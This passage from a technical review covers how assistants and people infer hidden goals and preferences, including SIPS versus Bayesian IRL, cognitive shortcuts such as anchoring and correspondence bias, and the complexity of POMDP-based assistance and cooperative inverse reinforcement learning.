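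The probability of a goal is the total weight of the samples that contain it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which computes values for every goal before the person acts. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS accuracy | IRL accuracy | SIPS time | IRL time |
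| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Collecting gems behind locked doors | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

The programs ran on different computers, but the number of states they examined shows a similar difference. In the gem task, SIPS examined about 2,100 states and Bayesian IRL examined 250,000. Bayesian IRL did better than SIPS on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. On the gem and server tasks, its accuracy was no better than guessing because its calculation of values had not converged.

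SIPS saves computation but loses some accuracy. A second version of Bayesian IRL, which was given in advance the states that the test paths would visit, ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on all four tasks. So did a method that computes a new optimal plan for every goal at every step, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS.

### When the true goal is missing

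A method that keeps a limited set of goals should make a predictable error. Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales, so a goal that is not in the set has probability zero and stays there, whatever the person does next. The probability that belongs to it goes to the goals that remain:

belief in a surviving goal = its exact probability ÷ the total exact probability of all survivors

Suppose the exact probabilities of four goals are 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. If the assistant omits the first goal, the probabilities of the others rise to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Each is 2.5 times too high, but the ratios between them are still correct, so the assistant can't tell from its beliefs that the best explanation is missing. It will therefore ask too few questions, as it would if it kept only the most probable goal.

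SIPS as tested considers only a finite list of goals that its designers supply, a limitation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. If a goal is not on the list, the algorithm never proposes it, and drawing more samples from the list cannot correct this.

Resampling can also drop a goal that looked unlikely early on. If a goal holds 2% of the weight and the algorithm independently draws 50 new samples, the chance that none of them contains that goal is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With 500 samples the chance is about 1 in 24,000, so more computation reduces this error. When a goal is dropped, early evidence has too much influence, because later actions cannot bring back a goal that has no samples left.

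The server task provides the best evidence that this happens. On paths from imperfect planners, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 both halfway and three quarters of the way along the path, with a standard deviation of 0.41 at each point. Those figures fit a pattern in which the true goal had a probability near 1 in four cases out of five and near 0 in the rest. The paths contained enough information to identify the goal, because the slower method that replans for every goal always ranked it first. A wrong model of the planner is an unlikely explanation, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated these paths with the planner that SIPS assumes. They ran these tests without rejuvenation, the step that can bring a dropped goal back. On optimal paths in the same task, SIPS gave the true goal a probability of 1.00 from the halfway point, so a limited set of samples does not always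 cause this problem.

SIPS can recover with rejuvenation. In one gem maze, the figure collects a key and opens a door as though it wants the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key it needs for the blue one. SIPS first rates yellow as more likely, then switches to blue when the figure turns back, as human observers did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that such cases require rejuvenation, which is hard to tune and can increase running time.

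An algorithm can also recover slowly without having dropped a goal. In the same maze, the method that replans for every goal also gave the yellow gem too much probability and was slow to raise the probability of the blue one, even though it keeps every goal. Its likelihood formula makes the blue gem much less likely because of the detour, so the error comes from its model of the planner, and more samples would not fix it.

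Programs that resample have a familiar problem with losing variety. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that when language models search for solutions by resampling, they are often left with copies of a few candidates too early. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reports that people who infer goals from a handful of guesses make a related mistake when early cues mislead them.

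Most recent successors use language models to suggest the goals. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes hypotheses about a person's thoughts and estimates how well they fit, without a planner. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that samples hypotheses and deletes the unlikely ones before the main inference. This saves work, but any mistaken deletion has the effect derived above. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares such a system with exact Bayesian inference, but every method received the same hypotheses, so the test measures errors in weighing goals and cannot detect a failure to suggest one.

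Two newer systems keep proposing hypotheses as they go. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) explains a demonstration with short computer programs, scores them with a planner, and uses a vision-language model to repair the parts that fit badly. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. A language model regularly suggests new goals that suit the scene. For example, it may suggest "put food in the oven" after the person opens the oven. The system then weights the goals based on the person's movements. In a study with 12 participants, this reduced steering time compared with existing methods and improved satisfaction.

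Fu and colleagues also add a check that the weights alone cannot provide, in which the robot returns full control to the person if their movements match none of the proposed goals. This catches a missing goal only when the proposed goals predict movements visibly different from the person's. Someone who picks up a sponge to disinfect it in the microwave may at first move exactly like someone about to wash a plate. If the language model suggested only the usual uses of a sponge, the robot would then be confident in the wrong goal, and the person would have to correct it.

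## How people infer each other's preferences, and where they err

People have to infer preferences just as an assistant does, and they usually do it within seconds. A guest who sees the cook take out bread guesses what lunch will be before the cook takes out the cheese. No brain can go through 2³⁰⁰ combinations of preferences, so people must use shortcuts, and psychologists can identify a shortcut by looking for the errors it should cause.

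### Inferring tastes from choices

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports an experiment in which 85 students ranked 47 cards by how strongly the choice on each card suggested a liking for a particular candy, X. Each card showed the bags of candy someone could choose from and the one they chose, which always contained X. For about half the students, the options were sets of electric shocks instead of candy, and the question was how well the person tolerated shock X.

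The model that Jern and colleagues tested uses the noisily rational formula and sets each bag's value to the sum of its candies' values. In their worked example, each candy is worth 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 1. Choosing X over A raises the probability that X is worth 2 to 0.51, and choosing X over both A and B raises it to 0.56. Taking a bag of four candies instead of a bag of one gives hardly any evidence about X, because almost anyone would do the same.

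The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. A simpler rule, based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the favourite, correlated at −0.51 for candy. This rule gives its highest score when someone takes the only bag on offer, because that choice was certain, but the students correctly saw that it showed nothing about the person's preferences.

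Some people use shortcuts that don't show up in averaged results. When the choices involved shocks, a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of options rejected, fitted the answers of 21 of 39 students better than the full model did, and the best feature differed between students. The comparison favours the simple rules somewhat, because Jern and colleagues fitted them to each student's answers but did not fit the full model at all.

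People also allow for others' mistakes. In a further experiment, participants took a repeated choice as stronger evidence than a single one, which they would have no reason to do if they expected everyone always to choose the best option. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues showed people a figure that wanted a red gem behind two doors but wasted a key on the first and so could not open the second. Observers named the red gem as its goal as soon as the first door opened. The noisily rational model shifted towards the yellow gem as the goal, because the figure could still reach only that one without a key. A model of someone who plans only a few steps ahead made the same inference as the observers, and its judgements correlated with theirs at 0.88 across 16 such paths.

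In all these tasks, the experimenters supplied a small set of possible answers. Exact inference is easy with a set that small, so people's good performance doesn't show how they cope when nobody has listed the possibilities.

### Guessing goals that nobody has listed

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* tests such a case. A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 animations in which someone stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. They typed guesses about the word, adding and removing guesses as the stack grew. It could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each animation could spell between 145 and 807 such words.

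The proposed explanation combines quick guessing with slower checking. When someone puts *i* on top of *nk*, the word "pink" comes to mind because it completes the letters. If the person then puts *t* on top of the *p* block, "pink" still completes the letters, but someone spelling it would not have buried a block they needed. The model therefore extends SIPS, the sampling algorithm from the maze and block tasks above, with a step that proposes new words after every action. It gives each new word this weight:

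weight = probability of the word and the actions together ÷ probability of proposing the word

The division stops a word from counting as likely merely because it comes to mind easily, but it can only correct the balance among words that have come to mind.

The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities overlapped with people's average guesses, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The model scored 0.35 when it kept two samples, exact inference scored 0.31, and guessing without checking scored at most 0.32. Two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so the model came fairly close to what any model could achieve. But it scored 0.34 with fifty samples, so this measure is weak evidence of how many guesses people keep in mind. The variation between people is better evidence, and the two-sample version matched it best. Exact inference from the same beliefs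 would give everyone the same answer, although differences in the words people know could also cause disagreement.

Some scenes began with misleading actions. In one, the early moves suggested "atom" or "custom", and both the participants and the two-sample model kept favoring those words for too long. Versions of the model with more samples mostly avoided this mistake, so it is an approximation error. The effect was even stronger in people than in the two-sample model. It may also be larger than measured, because the researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses on the grounds that participants had added guesses but never removed any. The researchers took this as a failure to follow the instructions, but some of those participants may have been reluctant to give up a guess.

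### What each shortcut should get wrong

Edward Vul and colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that when each sample takes time, the best number to draw before acting is often one. Suppose the exact probability that the cook wants a sandwich is 0.8. A guest who imagines one possible lunch, drawn with the correct probabilities, and fetches its ingredients will be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Imagining three lunches and going with the majority raises this to 0.74, and unlimited samples raise it only to 0.8.

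If people use this shortcut, their errors should be scattered, with no consistent direction. About one guest in five would fetch the soup ingredients, and a guest who had imagined only one lunch would not realize that another was possible. People do often spread their guesses across the options in proportion to the probabilities, even though they would do better by always choosing the likelier one. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, cites a study of whether people expect a tower of blocks to fall. Their answers fitted a model that runs three to seven mental simulations.

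Samples can also come from a chain of small adjustments to a first guess. Falk Lieder and colleagues showed that stopping such a chain early produces anchoring, an error toward the first guess. If each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error on average, about a third of the error is left after five adjustments and about 1% after twenty. Someone who is short of time should therefore show more anchoring. In experiments that Lieder and colleagues published in 2018, people adjusted their estimates less when they were penalized for taking time, and more when they were penalized for errors.

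People often start from their own view when they judge what others think. Nicholas Epley and colleagues found in 2004 that time pressure made people more likely to assume others saw things as they did, while paying them for accuracy made them less likely to. A guest who dislikes soup would then underestimate how much the cook wants it, but less so with more thought.

A third possibility is that people consider too few hypotheses. In *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017), Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman model someone who moves from one hypothesis to a similar one and soon stops. If people search this way, the wording of a question should change their answers. "Soup, stew or any other hot dish" brings likely dishes to mind, so people should rate it as more probable than "a hot dish", although the two mean the same. "Fondue or any other hot dish" should get a lower rating,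 because it starts the search among unlikely dishes. The researchers found both effects in a single task, where people judged what else a scene was likely to contain. The results only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

People may also learn to go directly from evidence to an answer, which is called amortised inference. *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), by Dasgupta and three colleagues, uses this idea to explain why people sometimes give too little weight to prior probabilities and sometimes too little to new evidence. A mind with limited capacity adapts to the problems it usually meets. A guest who has mostly known cooks whose first move revealed the menu will learn to rely on first moves, and will read too much into seeing a new cook take out bread if that cook uses bread with everything. Experience with unpredictable cooks would have the opposite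 effect. The researchers could produce either error by changing the mix of problems that participants saw beforehand. Extra time may not correct such an error, since the guest is not working out the answer afresh, but better practice or greater capacity would help.

### Character and situation

People tend to explain constrained behaviour by a person's character or attitudes, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. For example, a guest might conclude that the cook loves soup when the cook made it because the oven was broken. In the classic 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that an instructor had assigned the position, they thought the writer probably believed it.

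Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, proposed that people first infer a trait from behaviour, which takes little effort, and then correct for the situation, which takes more. In their first experiment, 47 students watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five. Subtitles showed the topic of each conversation. Some students saw embarrassing topics for those five clips, such as her sexual fantasies, while others saw only relaxing topics, such as world travel. Half of each group also had to memorize the topics. The students then rated how anxious she was in everyday life, on a 13-point scale.

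| Topics in the subtitles | No extra task | Memorizing the topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxing | 10.31 | 9.28 |
| Embarrassing | 7.79 | 8.88 |
| Difference | 2.52 | 0.40 |

Students without the extra task took the topics into account, judging the woman more anxious by nature if she was nervous while discussing travel than if she was nervous while discussing something embarrassing. Students who had to memorize the topics remembered them better but hardly used them in their judgments. As a result, they rated her as more anxious than the other students did when the topics were embarrassing, and less anxious when the topics were relaxing.

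In the second experiment, students heard a speech on abortion whose position the experimenters had assigned. The attitudes that students attributed to speakers on opposite sides differed by 3.3 points on a 13-point scale, and by 6.4 points among students who expected to write a speech themselves. Both experiments were small, with 10 to 13 people in each group, and the main result of the first was only just statistically significant. A preregistered study plan, *Moral Domains and Correspondent Judgments Under Cognitive Load* (2023), describes a planned replication of the effect of cognitive load.

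The basic bias, without any load, may not be an error at all. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, point out that it counts as one only if situations fully determine what people do. In their model, a situation of strength s and a disposition of strength d jointly set the probability a of an action:

log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

If 73% of visitors would donate to a museum unobserved, d is 1 for a typical visitor. If 92% donate while a guard watches, the guard contributes an s of about 1.5. A donation made while the guard watches is therefore still evidence of generosity, but weaker evidence than an unobserved donation.

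The same reasoning applies to the essays. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which about two thirds of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial policy. Suppose that half of students support Castro, and that every supporter and two thirds of opponents would write a pro-Castro essay if assigned one. The probability that the writer of such an essay is a supporter is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6. In Walker and colleagues' model, the inference from the essay to the writer's attitude almost disappears only when more than 98% of people would comply.

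The bias could also come from misspecification, if observers underestimate the power of situations, but one finding counts against this. When Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro study in 1995, their participants expected about 85% of writers to comply, more than the two thirds who did so in the other experiment. The participants' judgements about the writers were also consistent with their estimates.

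Walker and colleagues do not try to explain the experiments on mental load, and their account could not easily do so. Memorizing the topics does not change what the topics reveal about the woman in the clips, so an ideal observer would rate her the same with or without the extra task. So some of the ordinary bias may be sound inference, but the additional bias under load looks like an approximation error. Anchoring also predicts this additional bias, if people start from the behaviour and stop before adjusting for the situation.

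### Whether approximating Bayes is rational

Levy rejects the claim, often made about models like these, that people are rational because their errors are what a good approximation would produce. Philosophers who treat Bayes' rule as a standard for belief require exact conformity to it, and an approximation can break the laws of probability. For example, people sometimes judge it more likely that a tower will collapse with its red blocks landing in front of the blue ones than that it will collapse at all. Supporters of the simulation theory say this happens because people simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may be the cause, but says the judgement is still a fallacy.

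He also questions the word "approximate". A physicist's approximation is usually either a deliberate attempt to get an answer with little computation or a method known to come close to the right answer. The mind's shortcuts are typically neither, because people do not choose them and a handful of samples may give an answer that is far off.

Defenders reply that rationality should mean making the best use of limited time and computation, a standard that Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource rationality. The intractability theorems partly support this reply, because no physical mind could meet the exact standard on every problem. Levy answers that the reply changes the question from what someone ought to believe to how someone should use limited means to reach a goal. He would keep the exact standard as a measure of the best possible performance, and says that science in particular still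 needs it.

The guest who imagines only one lunch may be right to fetch the ingredients at once, since that may be the best use of the guest's time. But it is still a mistake to be certain about the cook's wishes when the probability is 0.8. A shortcut that is good enough for choosing the ham may therefore be too inaccurate for deciding whether to ask first.

### Whether culture makes people easier to read

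People may also make one another's behaviour easier to interpret, which the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls mindshaping. Members of a culture become more alike through imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, and he argues that this makes it feasible to infer their thoughts. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, tested this argument against the complexity results for inverse planning with several simultaneous goals. They distinguish the number of goals a person has at once from the number of values each goal can take. For example, "what to cook" is one goal that might have three possible values or three thousand.

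| Form of likeness | Does it make goal inference tractable? |
| --- | --- |
| People share most of their possible intentions | No, because the shared set can still be enormous |
| Everyone chooses from a small range of actions | No |
| Rituals keep the number of observed actions small | No |
| Customs lead people to pursue few goals at once | Yes, if each goal also has few possible values |
| Teaching and norms make behaviour less ambiguous | Yes, if each goal also has few possible values |

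Limiting actions does not help, even when combined with one of the limits on goals. If a cook has three goals with a thousand possible values each, there are a billion combinations, and knowing that all cooks use the same ten gestures does not shorten the list. As with inverse planning, the result for unambiguous behaviour holds only if the best explanation and the observed actions are jointly probable.

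Both favourable cases require goals with few possible values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no cultural mechanism that would ensure this. They suggest looking for one, or for a mental process that picks out the relevant goals. The quick proposals in the word-guessing experiment could be such a process, but they can leave out the true goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel also call the restriction on values necessary, which is too strong a claim because they have no result for unambiguous behaviour without it.

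If similarity does make people easier to read, an assistant that relies on it should do worst with people whose habits are unusual. It would tend to mistake their goals for more common ones. Zeppi and Blokpoel did not test this prediction, since their analysis is entirely mathematical.

### From people to machines

Researchers use a person's answers to estimate how many samples the person draws, and the estimate depends on how they assume guesses arise. The experiments also used simple tasks, and many participants were American students or online workers. Nor do the findings carry over directly to machines. A computer can keep 500 hypotheses where a person may keep two, and it can correct for the situation every time, however many other tasks it has. It also lacks people's usual starting assumption that others want what they would want themselves. That assumption causes anchoring, but it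 is often a good first guess about another person.

The mathematics of these shortcuts applies to programs as well as people. Any program that acts on one sample will make scattered errors, and any program that stops adjusting early will stay too close to its starting point. Researchers have to test a particular program to learn whether it takes either shortcut.

Human shortcuts can also affect machines through training data. Companies that build chat assistants pay people to compare answers, and these raters often have to guess what a stranger wanted from a short request. A hurried rater may think of only one purpose for the request, or start from their own tastes and adjust too little. A program that treats every comparison as a noisy but unbiased report of what the stranger wanted will learn the rater's mistake as though it were the stranger's preference. Because the program's model of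 the raters is misspecified, more computation won't correct the error, but giving the raters more time might.

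## The cost of planning to help someone whose goal is hidden

An assistant that could compute the exact posterior over a cook's preferences would still have to decide what to do. Suppose the sandwich and the soup are equally likely, and the assistant has time to fetch only one ingredient. Fetching the ham for the sandwich right away will be correct half the time, so it is worth 0.5. The assistant could instead clear the counter first, which helps with neither lunch but gives the cook room to start taking things out. The cook's first move will then raise the probability of one lunch to 0.8, and fetching the matching ingredient will be worth 0.8. Clearing the counter is the better first move only because it lets the assistant learn from what the cook does next.

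To discover this, the assistant has to work out a posterior for everything the cook might do next, and the best response to each. Inference alone requires a posterior only for what the cook actually did. If the cook and the assistant each have four possible moves per round, ten rounds can unfold in about a trillion ways.

### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) consists of sets of states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state and observation after each action, and a reward for each state. The planner cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(x) to every state x, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. In the kitchen, the state combines what is on the counter, which the assistant can see, with the hidden θ, so the uncertain part of the assistant's belief state is the posterior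 over θ.

The planner chooses between conditional plans, such as "fetch the bread, then slice the ham if the cook takes out a plate, or heat the stock if the cook takes out a pot". A plan's value under a belief is a weighted average:

value of the plan at b = Σ b(x) × value of the plan in state x

If p is the probability that the cook wants a sandwich, fetching ham is worth p and heating stock is worth 1 − p. Asking is worth 0.9 whatever p is, because the nuisance of the question subtracts 0.1. The assistant should therefore ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Comparing three plans is easy, but the number of plans grows very fast as they get longer. With four actions and four possible observations, a two-step plan requires five choices, one for now and one after each observation, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. A three-step plan requires 21 choices, so there are about 4.4 trillion plans.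 The QMDP shortcut avoids comparing them all by assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy takes polynomial time when the planner can see the state and is PSPACE-complete when it sees only part of it. With no observations, the problem is NP-complete, because the planner only has to find one good fixed sequence of actions. They also showed that unlimited computation in advance would most likely not help, because a program with a polynomial amount of time and memory for each decision still could not always act optimally. This limit also applies to a neural network of feasible size, however long it is trained.

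These results apply to tasks with a short, fixed number of steps. For tasks with no time limit, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether any policy achieves a given value. This is true even if later rewards are discounted, meaning they count for less, though discounting makes a nearly optimal policy computable. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, everything after step 180 adds less than 0.002 to a total that can reach 20, so the planner can ignore it. The remaining 180-step problem is finite but far too large to solve exactly in general.

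### When only the goal is hidden

An assistant solves a special kind of POMDP in which the person's goal is the only thing it cannot see, and that goal does not change. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli studied this case in 2010, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls it a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person draws a goal from a known distribution, then takes turns acting with the assistant. The assistant knows how likely the person is to take each action under each goal. If it also knew the goal, it could compute the best way to help in polynomial time.

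When the person's goal is hidden, finding the best way to help is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a completely predictable effect on the world. An ordinary short-horizon POMDP is only NP-complete under that restriction, but this problem remains PSPACE-complete because the person's own behavior is still unpredictable.

The proof turns a logical formula into a problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden. One example is the formula "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)". Each bracketed clause becomes a possible goal, and the person secretly picks one at random. The person sets x₁ by tossing a coin, the assistant then sets x₂, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. If the assistant sets x₂ to the opposite of x₁, both clauses are true and it always gets 1. If it had to set x₂ before the coin toss, it could get only 3/4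 on average. With longer formulas, the two take many turns, and the assistant can be certain of getting 1 only if the formula is true. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Inference is trivial in this example because coin tosses reveal nothing about the person's goal. The hard part is finding moves that suit every possible goal after every sequence of tosses. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. People usually reveal their goals in their first few actions, often without the assistant having to do anything to find out.

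### Help that the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues therefore study a narrower model in which the person is competent without help, always notices and accepts help that suits the goal, and loses nothing when the help is useless. Each of the person's actions has a matching offer, such as opening a door the person may want to go through or showing a shortcut to a computer folder. An accepted offer earns a reward of 1, and an ignored one earns 0.

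Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a short-sighted policy comes close to optimal. Under this policy, the assistant tracks which goals fit everything the person has done and weights them by their prior probabilities. It then makes the offer most likely to be acceptable, without considering what it might learn.

Each ignored offer removes at least half the remaining weight from the list of goals. Suppose the assistant puts out bread and the cook takes a pot instead. This rules out every goal for which bread was acceptable. If those goals held at least half the weight, at most half is left. If they held less than half, so did the goals that fit the pot, because the assistant chose the most widely acceptable offer, and only goals that fit the pot can remain.

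After n ignored offers, the list therefore holds at most 2⁻ⁿ of the original weight. The true goal never leaves the list, so n cannot exceed log₂(1/P(θ)). Averaging over goals gives

expected number of ignored offers ≤ Σ P(θ) × log₂(1/P(θ))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the assistant was at the start. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so the number of ignored offers is also the policy's regret, or how much less reward it gets than that assistant. With 1,024 equally likely dishes, the entropy is 10, and the cook ignores at most ten offers however long the meal takes to prepare. Fern and colleagues also describe a case with equally likely goals in which no policy can have fewer ignored offers than half the entropy, which would be five here.

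If the assistant starts from the wrong prior, the limit for each goal depends on the probability it assigned to that goal. If it gave the true goal a one-in-a-million chance, it may make 19 offers that the person ignores. If it left the true goal out, there is no limit on the number of ignored offers.

The bound limits mistakes but not computing time. For 300 independent yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to go either way, it allows at most 300 ignored offers. But to choose each offer, the assistant has to add up the weight of all the remaining combinations of preferences under which the person would accept it, the same kind of counting that makes exact inference hard. The bound is also uninformative for short tasks. With 1,024 dishes and only eight offers to make, the cook could ignore all eight without exceeding the bound.

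All three conditions are necessary to the argument. If the cook overlooks some useful ham and goes to the fridge, the assistant crosses the sandwich off its list and never restores it. If wrong help does damage, ten mistakes may do far more harm than missing ten bonuses, and one may be enough to ruin lunch if the assistant uses up the last of the bread. The best assistant would then sometimes wait until it was surer, but an assistant following the short-sighted policy always offers something. And if the cook acts at random, the assistant learns nothing about the goal when the cook declines an offer.

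The short-sighted policy is optimal if only one action is ever acceptable for each goal. The cook will then take that action whatever the assistant offers, so the offer does not affect what the assistant learns, and the assistant can choose each offer separately. When several actions are acceptable, the offer influences which one the cook takes, and so what the assistant learns. Minimizing the worst-case number of ignored offers is then NP-complete, even in a predictable world with a small fixed limit on the number of acceptable actions.

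### When the person plans too

Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits that the assistant knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which the person also chooses a policy. The game specifies the world states, the actions available to the person and to the assistant, the probability of each next state, a set of possible values of θ with a prior over them, a shared reward that depends on θ, and a discount factor. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the person sees θ. A solution is a pair of policies that earns the largest expected total reward.

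The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. A person with θ = 0.52 who ignored the assistant would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own output is worth 0.04 less, but an assistant that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

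Planning for two partners who see different things is NEXP-complete in general, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. One approach is to imagine a coordinator who sees only what both partners see and gives each a rule for turning private information into action. A partner's private information usually includes everything only they have observed, so the number of possibilities the coordinator has to track grows exponentially with time.

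In an assistance game, θ is the only private information and stays the same throughout, so the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. A kitchen with 100 world states and ten recipes has 1,000 hidden states at every step. The assistant can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ. If the task is short and the possible goals are few enough to list, the problem is in PSPACE, because a program can try the coordinator's rules one at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

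The reduction assumes perfect coordination. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. A cook who has never discussed signals with the assistant may not follow the cook's policy in that pair.

### From 4.2 million joint actions to four

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but many actions. Each action combines a rule for the person, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup", with an action for the assistant. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a kitchen where each player has four actions, which are to prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or to do nothing. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16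 rules, so the coordinator has 16 × 4 = 64 actions. With ten recipes, there are 4¹⁰ rules and the coordinator has 4¹¹ actions, about 4.2 million.

Malik and colleagues found that the planner does not need to list the rules. The standard algorithm, value iteration, works backwards from the last step. By the time it evaluates a plan for the assistant, it has already fixed how the assistant will respond to everything the person might do. The person knows θ, so for each recipe the planner can calculate which of the person's actions would lead to the most reward. Each recipe's value depends only on the action that the rule assigns to that recipe, so the planner can choose the actions separately:

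value of the best rule = Σ P(θ) × (value of the person's best action for θ)

For ten recipes, the planner compares 40 values instead of about a million rules. This modified Bellman update, which changes a step of value iteration, leaves only the assistant's four actions to search over. The plan is still optimal because the skipped rules are never better than the one the update keeps, whatever the assistant believes. The update also works for a person who chooses imperfectly, if the probability of each action depends on the values of the available actions, as in the noisily rational model.

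The table shows how long the two methods took in a smaller kitchen with two ingredients, where each player has three actions.

| Recipes | Joint actions | Standard update | Modified update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding ingredients slows both methods much more than adding recipes does. With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Every extra ingredient gives the assistant another action and another possible observation, because it observes the person's actions. The assistant has about 1.6 million possible three-step plans with two ingredients and 4.4 trillion with three, before the planner discards the inferior ones. The update does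 not reduce this growth. It also still needs a separate value for every θ, which is impossible for 2³⁰⁰ combinations of preferences.

Kitchen problems small enough to solve exactly show how a person and an assistant would best work together. Suppose a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In the optimal solution, the assistant starts with the meat while a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread would be more useful in itself, but both recipes use bread, so it wouldn't show the assistant which dish the person wants. The optimal pair always made the right dish, whereas pairs in which the person acted as though alone failed up to half the time.

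Most of this benefit depends on the person. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired different kinds of assistant with different kinds of person. Pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when the person taught, about 70% when the person chose perfectly but did not teach, and about 40% when the person chose noisily and did not teach. An assistant that assumed the person would choose perfectly but not teach still succeeded every time with a person who taught perfectly. Better planning by the assistant therefore cannot make up for a person who gives ambiguous signals.

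Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people worked with two virtual robots. They told participants which robot expected to be taught. That robot did only slightly better overall, but clearly better in the hardest task, which had five recipes. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. The study gives some support to the assumption that people teach, but the sample was small and mostly technical, and the game had only two steps.

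### How much two parties must say to agree

An assistance game assumes that the person and the assistant start from the same prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops this assumption and calculates how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree.

In Nayebi's model, N parties consider M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states of the world and an objective that scores every state from 0 to 1. The parties have different information and may have different priors. They announce the scores they expect and update on each other's announcements. They have reached agreement when, with probability above 1 − δ, no two of them differ by more than ε in the score they expect on any task. The main results assume that everyone is an honest and perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power, and that everyone knows which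 states the others could tell apart. Under those assumptions, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

M N² D + M³ N⁷ ÷ (ε² δ²)

For one person, one AI system and one task, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constant factors. The first term covers reaching a common prior, and the second covers agreeing once the person and the AI have one. Aaronson showed in 2005 that parties who start with a common prior can agree after a number of messages that does not depend on D. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so the first term would be far larger.

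Even parties that can reason without limit must communicate, because each lacks information that only the others have. Nayebi proves that for some sets of tasks, the parties must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however they communicate. This number grows in proportion to M, the number of tasks, because agreement on one task need not help with another.

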